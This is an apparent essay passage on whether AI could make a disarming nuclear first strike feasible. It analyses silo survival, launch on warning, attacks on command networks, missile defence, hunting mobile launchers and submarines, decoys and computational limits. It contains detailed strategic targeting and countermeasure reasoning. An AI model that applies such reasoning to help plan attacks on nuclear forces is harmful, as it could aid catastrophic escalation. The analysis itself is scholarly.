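They presented this as evidence that the balance had shifted, but did not claim that such an attack was likely or certain to work. Critics, including Bruce Blair and Chen Yali, replied that no leader could rely on the result. It depends heavily on Russian forces being at their peacetime level of alert. Within days of a crisis starting, Russia could change the result by sending a few submarines to sea and dispersing a few dozen launchers along country roads. The calculation is much better evidence that Russia was careless in 2006 than that the United States could disarm a Russia that expected an attack.

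In a later article, *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argue more broadly that accurate warheads are defeating hardening and better sensors are eroding concealment, the methods states have traditionally used to protect their weapons. The point about accuracy is hard to dispute. In 1983, Bunn and Tsipis wrote that Soviet submarine missiles were too inaccurate to attack silos. The attacker therefore had to use slower land-based missiles against them, and its first warheads would have reached the bomber bases more than 15 minutes before any reached the silos. Accurate submarine missiles reduce that difficulty. The claim about sensors is much more contested, and a disarming strike also requires finding the hidden weapons.

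Even in silos, more missiles may survive than this suggests. Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated Russian attacks on America's 400 silos for War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*. They ran each of four attacks 10,000 times and favoured the attacker by assuming that no Russian missile failed and no explosion disturbed another warhead. The smallest attack left about 205 missiles, and an attack with every deployed Russian ballistic missile left about 102. About 1,000 more warheads would remain on submarine missiles. The margin of error of plus or minus nine missiles reflects variation between runs and doesn't account for a wrong estimate of silo strength, which would shift every run in the same direction.

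*ICBM vulnerability*, an earlier review in the American Journal of Physics, predicted that American silos would certainly be vulnerable by the mid-1990s. The two findings differ less than they appear to, because a force that loses three quarters of its silos is vulnerable in any ordinary sense, even if a hundred surviving missiles could still destroy the attacker's cities.

### Launch on warning

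In the invented case, A's attack leaves B with three launchers on average, and 2.4 warheads get through. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that B launches all 300 missiles on warning, before the attack lands. A would then face 1,200 warheads, and if its defence still stopped 80 per cent of them, 240 would arrive. This possibility raises the overall average from 2.4 to about 26, while the chance that no warheads arrive falls only from 17 to 15 per cent. Launch on warning is therefore a particular problem for an attacker trying to limit damage, because even a modest chance of it can account for most of the warheads expected to arrive.

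An attacker can't rule out launch on warning by reading the other side's policy. When Bunn and Tsipis wrote, the United States had renounced it because of the danger of a catastrophic mistake, but they doubted that any Soviet planner could count on that policy holding once the United States had nearly 30 minutes of warning. The United States now keeps the option under the name "launch under attack", though its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of nuclear policy, says the country does not rely on it.

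Montoya and Kemp want the United States to give up the option of launching on warning. If an attack is real, they argue, the country will retaliate whether it launches early or late, so the option changes the outcome only when the warning is false. The president would have at most 20 minutes to decide, and perhaps none if the missiles came from a submarine close to the coast. American procedure requires both satellites and radar to detect an attack, but neither can determine whether a warhead is armed.

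The defender's warning system is as vulnerable to shared errors as the attacker's missiles are. Two independent sensors are unlikely to fail at the same moment, but one mistake can affect everything that depends on them. In November 1979, American warning screens showed 250 and then 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles because someone had left in place a training tape that simulated both the attack and its confirmation. In June 1980, a faulty chip made the screens show 200 missiles instead of 000.

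The case against launching early is strong for the United States, which has submarines at sea and would keep a hundred or more silo-based missiles after a first strike. It is weaker for a small nuclear power with twenty silos and nothing else, which might have to launch early or lose all its missiles. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the more a state doubts it could retaliate, the more willing it will be to accept risky AI automation. They think good automation could process warning data faster and give leaders more time to think, but that people under pressure may defer to a machine that is wrong.

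### Whether the order arrives

A surviving launcher does A no harm if it never receives an order. Scientific American's *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985) argued that command and communication systems may be as important as weapons in deterring an attack, although public debate concentrated on missiles and bombers.

In the invented case, suppose A has a 50 per cent chance of cutting off all of B's surviving launchers from B's leaders at once. The average number of warheads arriving halves, to 1.2, and the chance that none arrives rises from 17 to 58 per cent. If each launcher instead had a separate 50 per cent chance of being cut off, the average would still be 1.2, but the chance that none arrives would be only 41 per cent. An attacker therefore gains more from a failure that affects B's whole force than from the same average number of separate failures. This explains the interest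 in attacking NC3, and why governments build several networks that don't depend on one another.

If B has a fallback that would get orders to its surviving forces in 80 per cent of the cases where the main network fails, A's chance of complete success drops from 58 to about 25 per cent. The letters of last resort aboard British submarines are a fallback of this kind, because the instructions are already on board if communications are cut. An attacker does not know whether a given letter orders retaliation, and could not find out through sensors or by breaking into a network, because the letter is on paper, sealed in a safe on the submarine.

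The Soviet Perimeter system was more elaborate. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors that looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory once someone had switched the system on. If the system detected an explosion and found no working link to the leadership, a lower-level official in a protected bunker would decide whether to retaliate. This design complicates an attack because cutting off the leadership is one of the conditions that activates the fallback.

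How much AI would help an attacker here is very uncertain. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that AI was already having a large effect on cyber operations, and Winter-Levy agreed that nuclear networks almost certainly have weaknesses. But nuclear states use separate networks with different software and radio frequencies, and some parts may not be digital at all. An intruder would probably need to stay inside a network for a long time, risking discovery and retaliation. The defenders will also have AI, and it is unclear which side AI will help more. Some command posts, such as bunkers 700 metres underground, are beyond the reach of any intrusion or bomb. An AI system's success against ordinary commercial networks would give A little basis for estimating c.

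B would have trouble estimating that number too. According to Shanahan, no current model or simulation can capture how the whole American command system would behave in a real crisis. He wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. But he expected AI to spread through the intelligence, sensor and planning systems around it, where a small error could pass from one system to the next and reach a leader who did not know that AI had been involved. An attacker could also exploit each new connection between these systems.

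### Stopping what is launched

Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, sets the goal of a missile defence as a chosen probability that no warhead gets through, then calculates how well the interceptors and sensors must perform to meet it. This is the right goal for someone hoping to disarm an opponent, but it is much harder to meet than a high average interception rate. The invented defence discussed earlier stopped 80 per cent of the warheads and still let at least one through five times out of six.

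That calculation treated each interception as independent. If the defence instead has an 80 per cent chance of learning to recognise B's decoys and stopping every warhead, and otherwise stops none, the average number of arrivals is still 2.4. But the chance that nothing arrives is now 81 per cent, and in the remaining cases about a dozen warheads usually land. A machine-learning system could plausibly fail in this all-or-nothing way, because a mistake it had learned about decoys would affect every interception that relied on it.

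AI could improve several parts of a missile defence. Winter-Levy mentions predicting a missile's path, telling warheads from decoys by combining data from several sensors, and finding materials for lighter and more agile interceptors. The weak point is the training data, because a system learns to recognise decoys from examples, and the best examples come from watching an opponent's missile tests. The opponent knows this and can hide its decoys or add misleading features to its tests to mislead the system. A's defence would then perform very well against everything it had seen, but A would have no way of knowing how closely those tests resembled the real attack.

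Successes in smaller wars are a poor guide to i. Israel's Iron Dome protects small areas from fairly small rockets, while a defence of the United States would face intercontinental missiles that could come from several directions. Lalwani says that American interceptors would probably stop a single such missile, but that their success rate would fall sharply against a large salvo. A new defence also takes years to build, which gives an opponent time to add warheads and decoys, or to develop weapons the defence was not designed to stop. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo that is supposed to travel thousands of miles under water. A force-exchange model that counts only missiles and bombers would leave out Poseidon's contribution to retaliation.

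## Finding submarines and mobile missiles

The calculations of what would survive a strike assumed that A knew where B's launchers were. That is reasonable for silos but a large assumption for submarines at sea and launchers on the road, and a disarming strike has to hit all of them. Suppose B has 20 mobile launchers and five submarines away from their bases, and A's weapons never miss. If A has a 95 per cent chance of locating each one, independently of the others, its chance of locating all 25 is only 28 per cent.

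Even 95 per cent is hard to reach, because four things have to go right. A sensor must detect an object. An analyst or a program must identify it as a missile launcher rather than a timber lorry. A must then track it without losing it behind a hill or confusing it with another lorry. Finally, the position must still be correct when a weapon arrives. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, A has a correct position for a given target 81 per cent of the time, and for all 25 targets less than 1 per cent of the time.

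Identification can produce many false alarms because launchers are rare and lorries are common. Suppose a program recognises all 20 of B's launchers but mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. In a country with 100,000 lorries, it will report about 120 launchers, of which about 100 will be lorries. A might be able to attack all 120, but if the program mistook one lorry in a hundred, it would report more than 1,000.

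### How far a launcher can drive

A launcher that leaves its last known position at speed v, in a direction A can't predict, will be somewhere inside a circle of radius vt after a time t. The area that A has to search or attack is

πv²t².

Because the delay is squared, halving it cuts the area to a quarter. The table below is for a launcher that can drive at 40 km/h. Its last column gives the number of warheads needed to cover the whole circle, assuming that one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km.

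| Delay | Distance the launcher can drive | Area | Warheads to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 8 |
| 22 minutes | 14.7 km | 676 km² | at least 29 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 km² | at least 54 |

With a 30-minute delay, A would need more than 1,000 warheads to be sure of destroying all 20 of B's launchers, compared with 60 for a 5-minute delay.

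The delay runs from the last observation until the weapon lands. Suppose the 30 minutes consist of 10 minutes since a satellite last passed over, 8 minutes to transmit and analyse its image, 2 minutes to send the coordinates to a missile and 10 minutes of flight. AI could cut the 8 minutes to almost nothing, which would leave about 22 minutes and nearly halve the area. But the time between satellite passes depends on how many satellites are in orbit, and the flight time depends on the missile. Even if everything else were instantaneous, a ten-minute flight would leave an area of 140 km². To do better, A would need a weapon that can receive new coordinates in flight and steer towards them, or one already waiting nearby, such as a drone.

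The full circle is the worst case for A. If the launcher has to stay on one straight road, after half an hour it is somewhere along a 40 km stretch, which seven warheads would cover. A launcher parked for the night won't have moved. AI could also study months of patrols and learn which roads the crews prefer. B's crews can defeat this by tossing a coin to choose their route, as Fearon's general does.

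The formula applies to submarines too. They are slower than launchers, but an attacker may go much longer between sightings. A submarine moving at 5 knots, or about 9 km/h, could be anywhere in an area of about 270 km² an hour after the last contact. After a day, the area is about 155,000 km², larger than Greece.

### The case for alarm

Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of the New START arms treaty with Russia, warned in 2021 that widespread sensors and fast analysis of their data could expose both submarines and mobile missiles. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken, 2020) links AI to a new nuclear arms race. James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear strategy, has pointed out that swarms of drones might search for hidden forces. The worry is that submarines and mobile missiles used to be safe partly because nobody could look through enough data in time, and that they are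 losing this protection.

Satellite imaging has become cheaper. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) compare the French SPOT satellites of the late 1980s with the SkySats that Planet operates today. A SPOT satellite weighed 1,800 kg, cost $200 million and could resolve details about 10 metres across, while a SkySat weighs 110 kg, costs less than $5 million and can resolve details of half a metre. Launch costs have also fallen, from about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy.

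In 2015 the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued that most scholars had seriously overestimated how hard it is to find hidden nuclear forces. During the Cold War, the United States spent enormous sums on intelligence for a possible first strike and found new ways to track both submarines and mobile missiles. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes how the tracking worked at sea. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to sail through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get close enough to the United States. American microphones on the seabed there picked them up and gave a rough position, and aircraft and submarines then closed in.

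By the 1980s, longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay near home. The Americans followed them by towing microphones behind ships and tapping Soviet undersea cables. The commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s said that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

Pimpale adds that a peacetime strike without warning, as in Lieber and Press's model, would catch Russian or Chinese mobile launchers in their garrisons. The attacker would then need to find only the few submarines at sea. It could track them secretly for years and attack on a day when it happened to know where they all were. The defender might never learn that anyone was following its submarines, just as Soviet leaders may not have known how exposed theirs were.

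This is a serious argument against assuming that submarines can't be found. But the Americans had unusually favourable conditions, because Soviet submarines were noisy and had to leave port through a few narrow waters. Pimpale himself thinks the United States has probably lost the ability to track Russian and Chinese submarines as confidently. A retired US Navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the navy to be highly certain of finding them when a crisis began.

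### Tracking launchers from orbit

Radar is the most useful sensor for finding launchers because it works at night and through cloud. A synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes a satellite collects as it moves, producing a much sharper picture than its small antenna could alone. Pimpale reports that even commercial radar satellites can now image moving objects the size of a truck, and estimates that radar satellites pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes. If a launcher drove off just after a satellite passed, the search area would grow to 1,257 km² before the next one arrived, not counting time for analysis or flight.

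Ordinary photography leaves longer gaps. According to Fetter and Sankaran, Planet's 21 SkySats can photograph a given place six times a day on average, and the company plans to raise this to as many as 30. Even 30 evenly spaced visits would be 48 minutes apart, long enough for a launcher to drive 32 km. That is far too infrequent to follow a lorry, though it is enough to monitor a building site. A sample research proposal, the Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, argues that earlier writers overestimated what satellites could do against mobile missiles because they played down such gaps.

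MacDonald modelled the whole problem in *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He designed several sets of radar satellites and simulated many random cases to see how often each would detect a launcher. He then modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's location would grow, and assigned warheads to cover the area where it could be, much as in the table above. He tested attacks on an equal and on a weaker opponent, using forces based on real ones. Tracking required at least 50 satellites, depending on the conditions, and the whole system would cost a few hundred billion dollars.

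A rich state could afford that, and falling launch costs may have made the price too high. MacDonald's more important finding concerns the defender, whose countermeasures are cheap or already available. He concluded that radar satellites were therefore unlikely to undermine the survivability of mobile missiles in any meaningful way. Pimpale, who draws on MacDonald's later work, lists the main ones:

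- Crews can park in a shelter whenever a satellite is overhead and drive when none is.
- They can patrol in mountains, because the radar looks sideways and cannot see behind a ridge.
- The defender can cover stretches of road with metal mesh, which blocks radar in the way that the mesh in a microwave door keeps the microwaves in.
- It can jam the radar, or send out decoys that behave like launchers.

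Pimpale thinks a defender could put all of these in place within a few months. Continuous coverage would defeat the first, because there would be no safe time to drive. He expects the attacker to respond to the others too. Cameras can see through mesh in daylight and clear weather, so the defender would add opaque fabric. Satellites with lasers tuned to exhaust gases might then detect an engine running inside, so the defender would have to seal and ventilate the tunnels or use electric launchers. The defender would then have swapped cheap vehicles on public roads for an expensive network in a known place. Pimpale compares it to the shelters the United States planned for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s.

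Even launchers hidden perfectly in a tunnel can be destroyed if the attacker has enough warheads to cover its whole length. If each warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, and the tunnel gives no protection against the explosion, 80 warheads would cover 480 km. B would need a longer or stronger tunnel, or an opponent with few warheads to spare. Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* reached a similar conclusion about China's DF-31 missile. Fairly simple countermeasures made it doubtful that the radar system the United States was then proposing could track the launchers persistently, but the American arsenal was so large that the launchers' survival was not guaranteed. Neither side could be fully confident of an advantage. Better tracking would therefore matter most to an attacker without enough warheads to cover every place a launcher might be.

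### Listening for submarines

Sea water quickly absorbs most light and radio waves but carries sound a long way, so navies look for submarines mainly by listening. The speed of sound in water depends on temperature, pressure and salt, and sound bends towards water where it travels more slowly. In the deep ocean this can trap sound in a layer and carry it for hundreds of miles, which is how the American seabed microphones worked. Shallow coastal seas don't have this layer. Elsewhere the sound bends away and leaves zones where a listener hears very little. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming will affect how sound travels and therefore how well submarines can hide. An AI system trained on old recordings would need new ones as the ocean changes.

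Passive sonar only listens, so it doesn't reveal the searcher. Designers have responded by making submarines quieter, for example by isolating the machinery from the hull. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, finds that passive sonar's range seems to be shrinking against all submarines, despite better equipment. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally run into each other. HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant, both armed with nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

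AI could most plausibly help by picking out a faint submarine from background noise, but Stefanick explains how false alarms limit this. A detection program has to decide whether each sound contains a submarine or only noise, and searching a large area involves thousands or millions of these decisions an hour. A more sensitive program misses fewer submarines but raises more false alarms. If A's sensors make a million decisions an hour and raise a false alarm once in 100,000, they will produce ten false alarms an hour, or 240 a day, and A would have to send something to check each one.

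Better software, a longer row of microphones, or more listening time can each reduce the number of submarines missed without adding false alarms. But long rows are awkward to tow, the submarine moves while the searcher listens, and the ocean scrambles the sound. Stefanick expects processing to improve further, but probably not enough to make up for quieter submarines.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of powerful low-frequency systems at roughly 50 to 100 km. But the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, so it can avoid the searcher.

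The search itself adds more uncertainty. A ship looking for a wreck can cover the whole area in one pass by sailing in parallel lines, but a submarine may move into a strip that has already been searched. The standard formula for a random search gives a probability of detection of 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of times the searcher could have covered the whole area. The probability is 63 per cent when n is 1 and 95 per cent when n is 3, and it never reaches 100 per cent.

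### Radar, lidar and underwater drones

Pimpale accepts that better sonar alone would probably not be enough. He proposes combining it with radar and lidar satellites and large fleets of underwater drones, though he accepts that no single part would be decisive. He thinks a state with a sufficient lead in AI could build this surveillance system in two to four years.

Radar cannot detect a deep submarine directly, so it has to pick up traces of the submarine's wake on the surface. Stefanick finds evidence that this can work in certain conditions, but no evidence that it can reliably find deep, slow-moving missile submarines in the open ocean. Pimpale thinks radar is a bigger threat to Russian and Chinese submarines, which often patrol in shallower water.

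Lidar measures the reflections of laser pulses. Pimpale says it can detect a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, and that China is developing a system to reach 500 metres. Lidar doesn't work through cloud or ice, but he points out that an attacker can wait for good weather. If B's five submarines are in separate regions, each clear half the time, all five regions will be clear at once about 3 per cent of the time, or roughly one day a month. Waiting could work, but only if no submarine was too deep or under ice that day and A was ready to attack everything else.

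Magnetic sensors detect the disturbance that a large steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive works at only ten times the range. According to Pimpale, conventional sensors work at a few hundred metres, and a Chinese device built in 2017 could work at 6 km. A range of 6 km would help a searcher who already knew roughly where to look, but would be of little use for searching an ocean.

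The most speculative idea is to detect neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and no shield can stop. Almost all of them pass through detectors too, so detectors have to be very large. One of the best-known neutrino observatories uses about 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale hopes quantum effects might make a much smaller detector possible, though nobody knows whether this is physically feasible.

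Underwater drones are the most practical part of the plan. Suppose each of A's drones detects any submarine within 10 km on either side and travels at 20 km/h, so that it searches 400 km² an hour. A hundred drones could cover a million square kilometres in 25 hours, and would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a given submarine in about three days. For the same chance across 30 million square kilometres of ocean, they would need about three months. A much larger fleet could search faster, but 10 km is an optimistic detection range for a very quiet submarine, and halving the range would double the time.

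The drones would then have to follow what they found. Pimpale thinks AI could make them independent enough to do this, and that small nuclear power sources could keep them running. At present, diesel engines are noisy, and a small drone's microphones are close to its motor. A submarine could also lead its pursuer past friendly warships or seabed sensors, a practice the Soviet navy called "delousing". Attaching a tracking device to the hull would avoid a chase. Stefanick considers this very unlikely to work, because the defender can guard and inspect its submarines in port, and could detect any signal strong enough for the attacker to receive.

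Drones are most useful in small seas, where China and Russia keep many of their submarines. But the two countries choose these waters because they can defend them with aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors. Searching there is different from searching for American missile submarines, which travel without escorts and can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean.

### Combining weak clues

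The searcher's best hope is sensor fusion, which combines evidence from several sensors about the same object. Suppose the odds that a patch of sea contains a submarine are 1 to 10,000. Sonar picks up a sound that is 100 times more likely if a submarine is there, which improves the odds to 1 to 100. Radar then finds a surface pattern that is also 100 times more likely if a submarine is there, which makes the odds even. Together the two clues would justify sending an aircraft, though either one alone would leave the odds at only 1 to 100.

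This works only if the clues are independent. If a passing cargo ship caused both the noise and the surface pattern, the radar has added almost nothing. The system must also work out which observations belong to the same object. Five unlabelled contacts at noon can be matched with five contacts an hour later in 120 ways, and ten with ten in more than 3.6 million. AI can help by ruling out the many matches that would require impossible speeds, but it can't recover information that none of the sensors collected.

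Governments are investing in such systems. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a Chinese project with five layers of sensors from the seabed to space. During exercises near Vladivostok in August 2025, Chinese and Russian naval forces shared the tracks of their contacts in real time, but sharing data is easier than finding a missile submarine that is trying to hide.

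Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for the next 20 years and beyond. Searchers will always have to deal with background noise, jamming and decoys, and he expects methods of protecting submarines to improve faster than threats to them. One reason is that the same sensors and drones are easier to install and maintain near home, where they can protect a country's own submarines, than in waters close to an opponent. The United States also has fewer attack submarines for hunting missile submarines, down from 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

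In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) also considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. He examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and new sonar, and found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar offered a real improvement in detection, and that this improvement was gradual.

Pimpale replies that Stefanick expects the rival powers to improve at similar rates, and that a large lead in AI would change this. He estimates that even with very advanced AI, a new submarine would take at least five to seven years to build, while new satellites might take one or two. A state's submarines could therefore be exposed for several years before it could replace them. This is a fair criticism of any forecast based on steady progress. But the defender could sometimes protect its existing submarines by ordering them to go deeper, slow down or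 patrol under the ice, and AI would not change how quickly a magnetic field fades with distance or how far a laser reaches through water. The danger would be greatest for a state with noisy submarines and few safe places to send them.

### Hunts for mobile launchers in wartime

The best-documented hunt for mobile missiles took place in 1991, when Iraq fired about 88 Scud missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, most of them from mobile launchers. The American-led coalition controlled the skies and made about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's missile forces. Aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study that the US Air Force commissioned after the war, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. It concluded that most, and perhaps all, of the objects they hit were decoys, tanker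 trucks or other vehicles that looked like launchers on sensors.

Scud launchers were often easy to detect, because a launch lights up the sky, but they were harder to identify. According to William Rosenau of RAND, patrolling aircraft saw mobile launchers on 42 occasions but could identify the target well enough to attack on only eight. In a later study for the US Air Force's Air University, Stanley recommended developing persistent surveillance and the ability to tell possible targets apart before striking. Modern image recognition would help with identification, so Iraq's success in hiding its launchers in 1991 doesn't prove that mobile launchers would escape today.

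The campaigns against Iran in 2025 and 2026 used far better drones, satellites and software. During the twelve-day war of June 2025, Israel's military said it had put roughly half of Iran's missile launchers out of action. Iran still fired more than 500 ballistic missiles. The Israeli figure is a combatant's own estimate, and such estimates proved badly wrong in 1991. Even if it is accurate, about half the launchers were left. The Associated Press reported that Israeli intelligence had used AI to sift through large amounts of data while preparing the attack. This is evidence that AI helped choose targets in advance, but it does not establish how much AI helped find launchers on the move.

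Destroying half an enemy's launchers can be a great success in a conventional war, because each one destroyed reduces the number of missiles fired the next day. Israel also had twelve days, and could look for launchers after their firing had revealed their positions. An attacker attempting a disarming nuclear strike would have to find every launcher before any had fired.

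## Deception and the limits of computation

In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. That period is over, and mobile launchers can still hide. Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that such predictions keep failing for reasons that faster computers won't remove. In *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), a review of the book, Herbert Lin of Stanford University separates two claims. One is that some data may be planted or faulty, and an analyst can't tell from the data alone which to trust. The other is that even with good data, working out which situation fits all the evidence may take far too long.

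### Which data to trust

Suppose A's satellites find 100 vehicles that each give off as much heat as a running missile launcher. B may have 100 launchers, or 20 launchers and 80 lorries with heaters. The readings are the same in both cases, so a second look with the same camera doesn't help. A spy in B's army might report that the heaters don't exist, but A would then have to judge whether the spy was really working for B.

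As Lin puts it, an analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore or play down, and that theory has to come from outside the data. If the theory is wrong, the analyst may get a worse answer than before.

Bayes' rule, the formula behind the earlier example of combining sonar and radar clues, shows where the theory enters:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the clue from a launcher ÷ chance of the clue from a decoy).

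Suppose one vehicle in ten is a launcher, so the odds that a given vehicle is one are 1 to 9. If 90 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of decoys give off heat, the odds that a warm vehicle is a launcher are 10 to 1. But if B has fitted heaters to 90 per cent of its decoys, the odds stay at 1 to 9. A therefore needs an assumption about B's behaviour before it can interpret any picture. If nobody on A's side has thought of heaters, A has in effect given them a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise it. According to the bookseller Hugendubel's contents list, Geist devotes one appendix to this Bayesian view of camouflage and deception and another to the mathematics of tracking.

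The argument rules out certainty, but some data are still more reliable than others. If A has watched a vehicle fire a missile, it can be sure that the vehicle is not a lorry with a heater. B would also find it expensive to mislead a camera, a radar and a spy in the same way. Some doubt would remain, though, and a disarming strike requires near certainty.

### One hundred launchers and 900 decoys

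Suppose B has 100 launchers and 900 decoys, and A has found all 1,000 objects. A uses a classifier, a program that sorts images into types, which flags 95 per cent of the launchers and 5 per cent of the decoys as launchers. A's target list then contains 95 launchers and 45 decoys, and omits 5 launchers.

B now improves its decoys until the classifier flags half of them as launchers. A's list grows from 140 targets to 545, of which 450 are decoys, and it still leaves out 5 launchers. If A has 545 warheads that never miss, the better decoys make it use 405 more warheads but save no more launchers. If A has only 300, it can attack just over half the list, and about 48 launchers survive instead of 5.

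A can also lower the score at which the classifier flags an object. As with sonar, the classifier then misses fewer real targets but raises more false alarms. To have a 90 per cent chance of flagging all 100 launchers, A must flag each one with a probability of 99.9 per cent. The table shows the resulting false alarms if the scores for launchers and decoys follow bell curves of the same width.

| Decoys | Launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | Launchers missed, on average | Targets |
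|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 45 | 5 | 140 |
| Improved | 95% | 450 | 5 | 545 |
| Original | 99.9% | 379 | 0.1 | 479 |
| Improved | 99.9% | 833 | 0.1 | 933 |

The less strict classifier is almost useless against the improved decoys, because A might as well attack all 1,000 objects. The contest then depends on whether A can build warheads faster than B can build decoys. B could also disguise its launchers as decoys, which would directly increase the number of launchers A misses.

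### When the answer takes too long

In the decoy calculation, A could judge each object separately, so 1,000 objects required only 1,000 small decisions. The work can grow much faster when the clues are linked. Suppose a fuel lorry visited one of three sites last night, a radio message suggests that either two of those sites are active or none are, and similar clues tie each site to several others. A then has to find a combination of answers about the sites that fits every clue.

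If each object is either a launcher or a decoy, n objects have 2ⁿ possible combinations. A computer that checked a billion billion combinations a second would need about a second for 60 objects and about 40,000 years for 100. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more objects in the same time.

A huge number of combinations doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A thousand names can be arranged in more orders than there are atoms in the visible universe, but a computer can alphabetize them almost instantly because it doesn't have to try every order. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when no such shortcut works in every case, so the time needed grows explosively with the size of the problem.

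Geist compares the task to getting approval from a bureaucracy in which a clerk who is about to sign one form may demand another form first. Even if the clerks work overtime, approval may take centuries. Lin concludes that extra data can rule out false pictures of the battlefield, but that the computing needed to fit everything together may grow faster than anyone can supply it.

That can happen, but more data can also make the work easier. If every submarine had a distinctive engine noise, A could immediately match one hour's contacts with the next hour's. A can also ignore data it can't process in time. The work is hardest when each new clue links more objects without identifying any of them.

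### What computer scientists have proved

Lin's review explains Geist's argument without naming a theorem, but there are proofs about several closely related problems, including matching observations to objects. A computer can easily pair the contacts from two scans of the sea, even when there are thousands, but finding the best match across three or more scans is NP-hard in general. A fast method that worked in every case would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

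Hidden information makes planning harder too. In a Markov decision process, the planner can't be sure what its actions will do but always sees the current situation, and the time needed to plan grows only moderately with the size of the problem. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, part of the situation is hidden. According to a lecture from Tel Aviv University, POMDPs with a limited number of steps are PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Most computer scientists think such problems take exponential time in the worst case, though nobody has proved it.

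If there is no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can calculate, for every POMDP, the best possible chance of reaching a chosen goal. *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2003 proof of this by Madani and colleagues.

The closest match to A and B is a game in which two teams compete and each player has private information. In *Competition Adds Complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved that deciding whether one team has a strategy that comes out ahead on average is complete for NEXP with an oracle for NP. The oracle is an imaginary device that instantly answers any NP problem. Problems this hard provably take at least exponential time in the worst case.

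These proofs describe how the computation required grows as a type of problem gets larger. They do not show that any particular war is too hard to analyse, since some large problems of each type are easy to solve. The 2003 proof also allows a plan to run for ever, whereas a first strike is over within hours.

### Whether a strike can use an approximate answer

Lin himself gives two reasons why the task may not be hopeless. The first is that intractability concerns the worst case, which a commander may never meet. Delivery firms plan routes for thousands of parcels every day, although finding the very best route is intractable in general. A designer who knew B's roads, bases and habits well enough might show that the hardest situations don't arise in practice.

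Unlike a delivery firm, A faces an opponent, B, that would want to create the hard cases and might know how if it had stolen A's software. But B's choices are limited too, because it has only so many roads and vehicles and must keep its forces ready to fire.

Lin's other reason is that a nearly optimal answer often takes far less computing than the best one. Some approximation methods guarantee how close their answer will be to the best one, for instance within a factor of two. These guarantees depend on assumptions about the problem, and if the assumptions are wrong, the answer may be far from the best.

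A disarming strike can tolerate approximations that waste warheads, but not ones that miss launchers. A plan guaranteed to find 99 of B's 100 launchers would leave one, perhaps with four warheads. That would be a superb result for damage limitation, but it would not disarm B. A target list guaranteed to include every launcher, but up to twice as long as necessary, could disarm B if A had enough warheads. Even that guarantee would cover only the hiding places A had thought of, so A would still have to decide which data to trust.

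In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern objects that the idea that complexity theory will keep AI weak ignores extra computing resources, improvements that make a program much faster without changing how its work grows with the size of the problem, and the large gains that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. This is persuasive about most contests, where a player only has to do better than the opponent. A disarming strike has to meet a much higher standard, because outwitting 99 of B's 100 launcher crews would still leave one able to fire.

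Unlimited computing power would overcome intractability, but it would not help A distinguish a launcher from a decoy that gives identical readings. Geist's claim about untrustworthy data is therefore stronger than his claim about intractability.

### "Fog of war machines"

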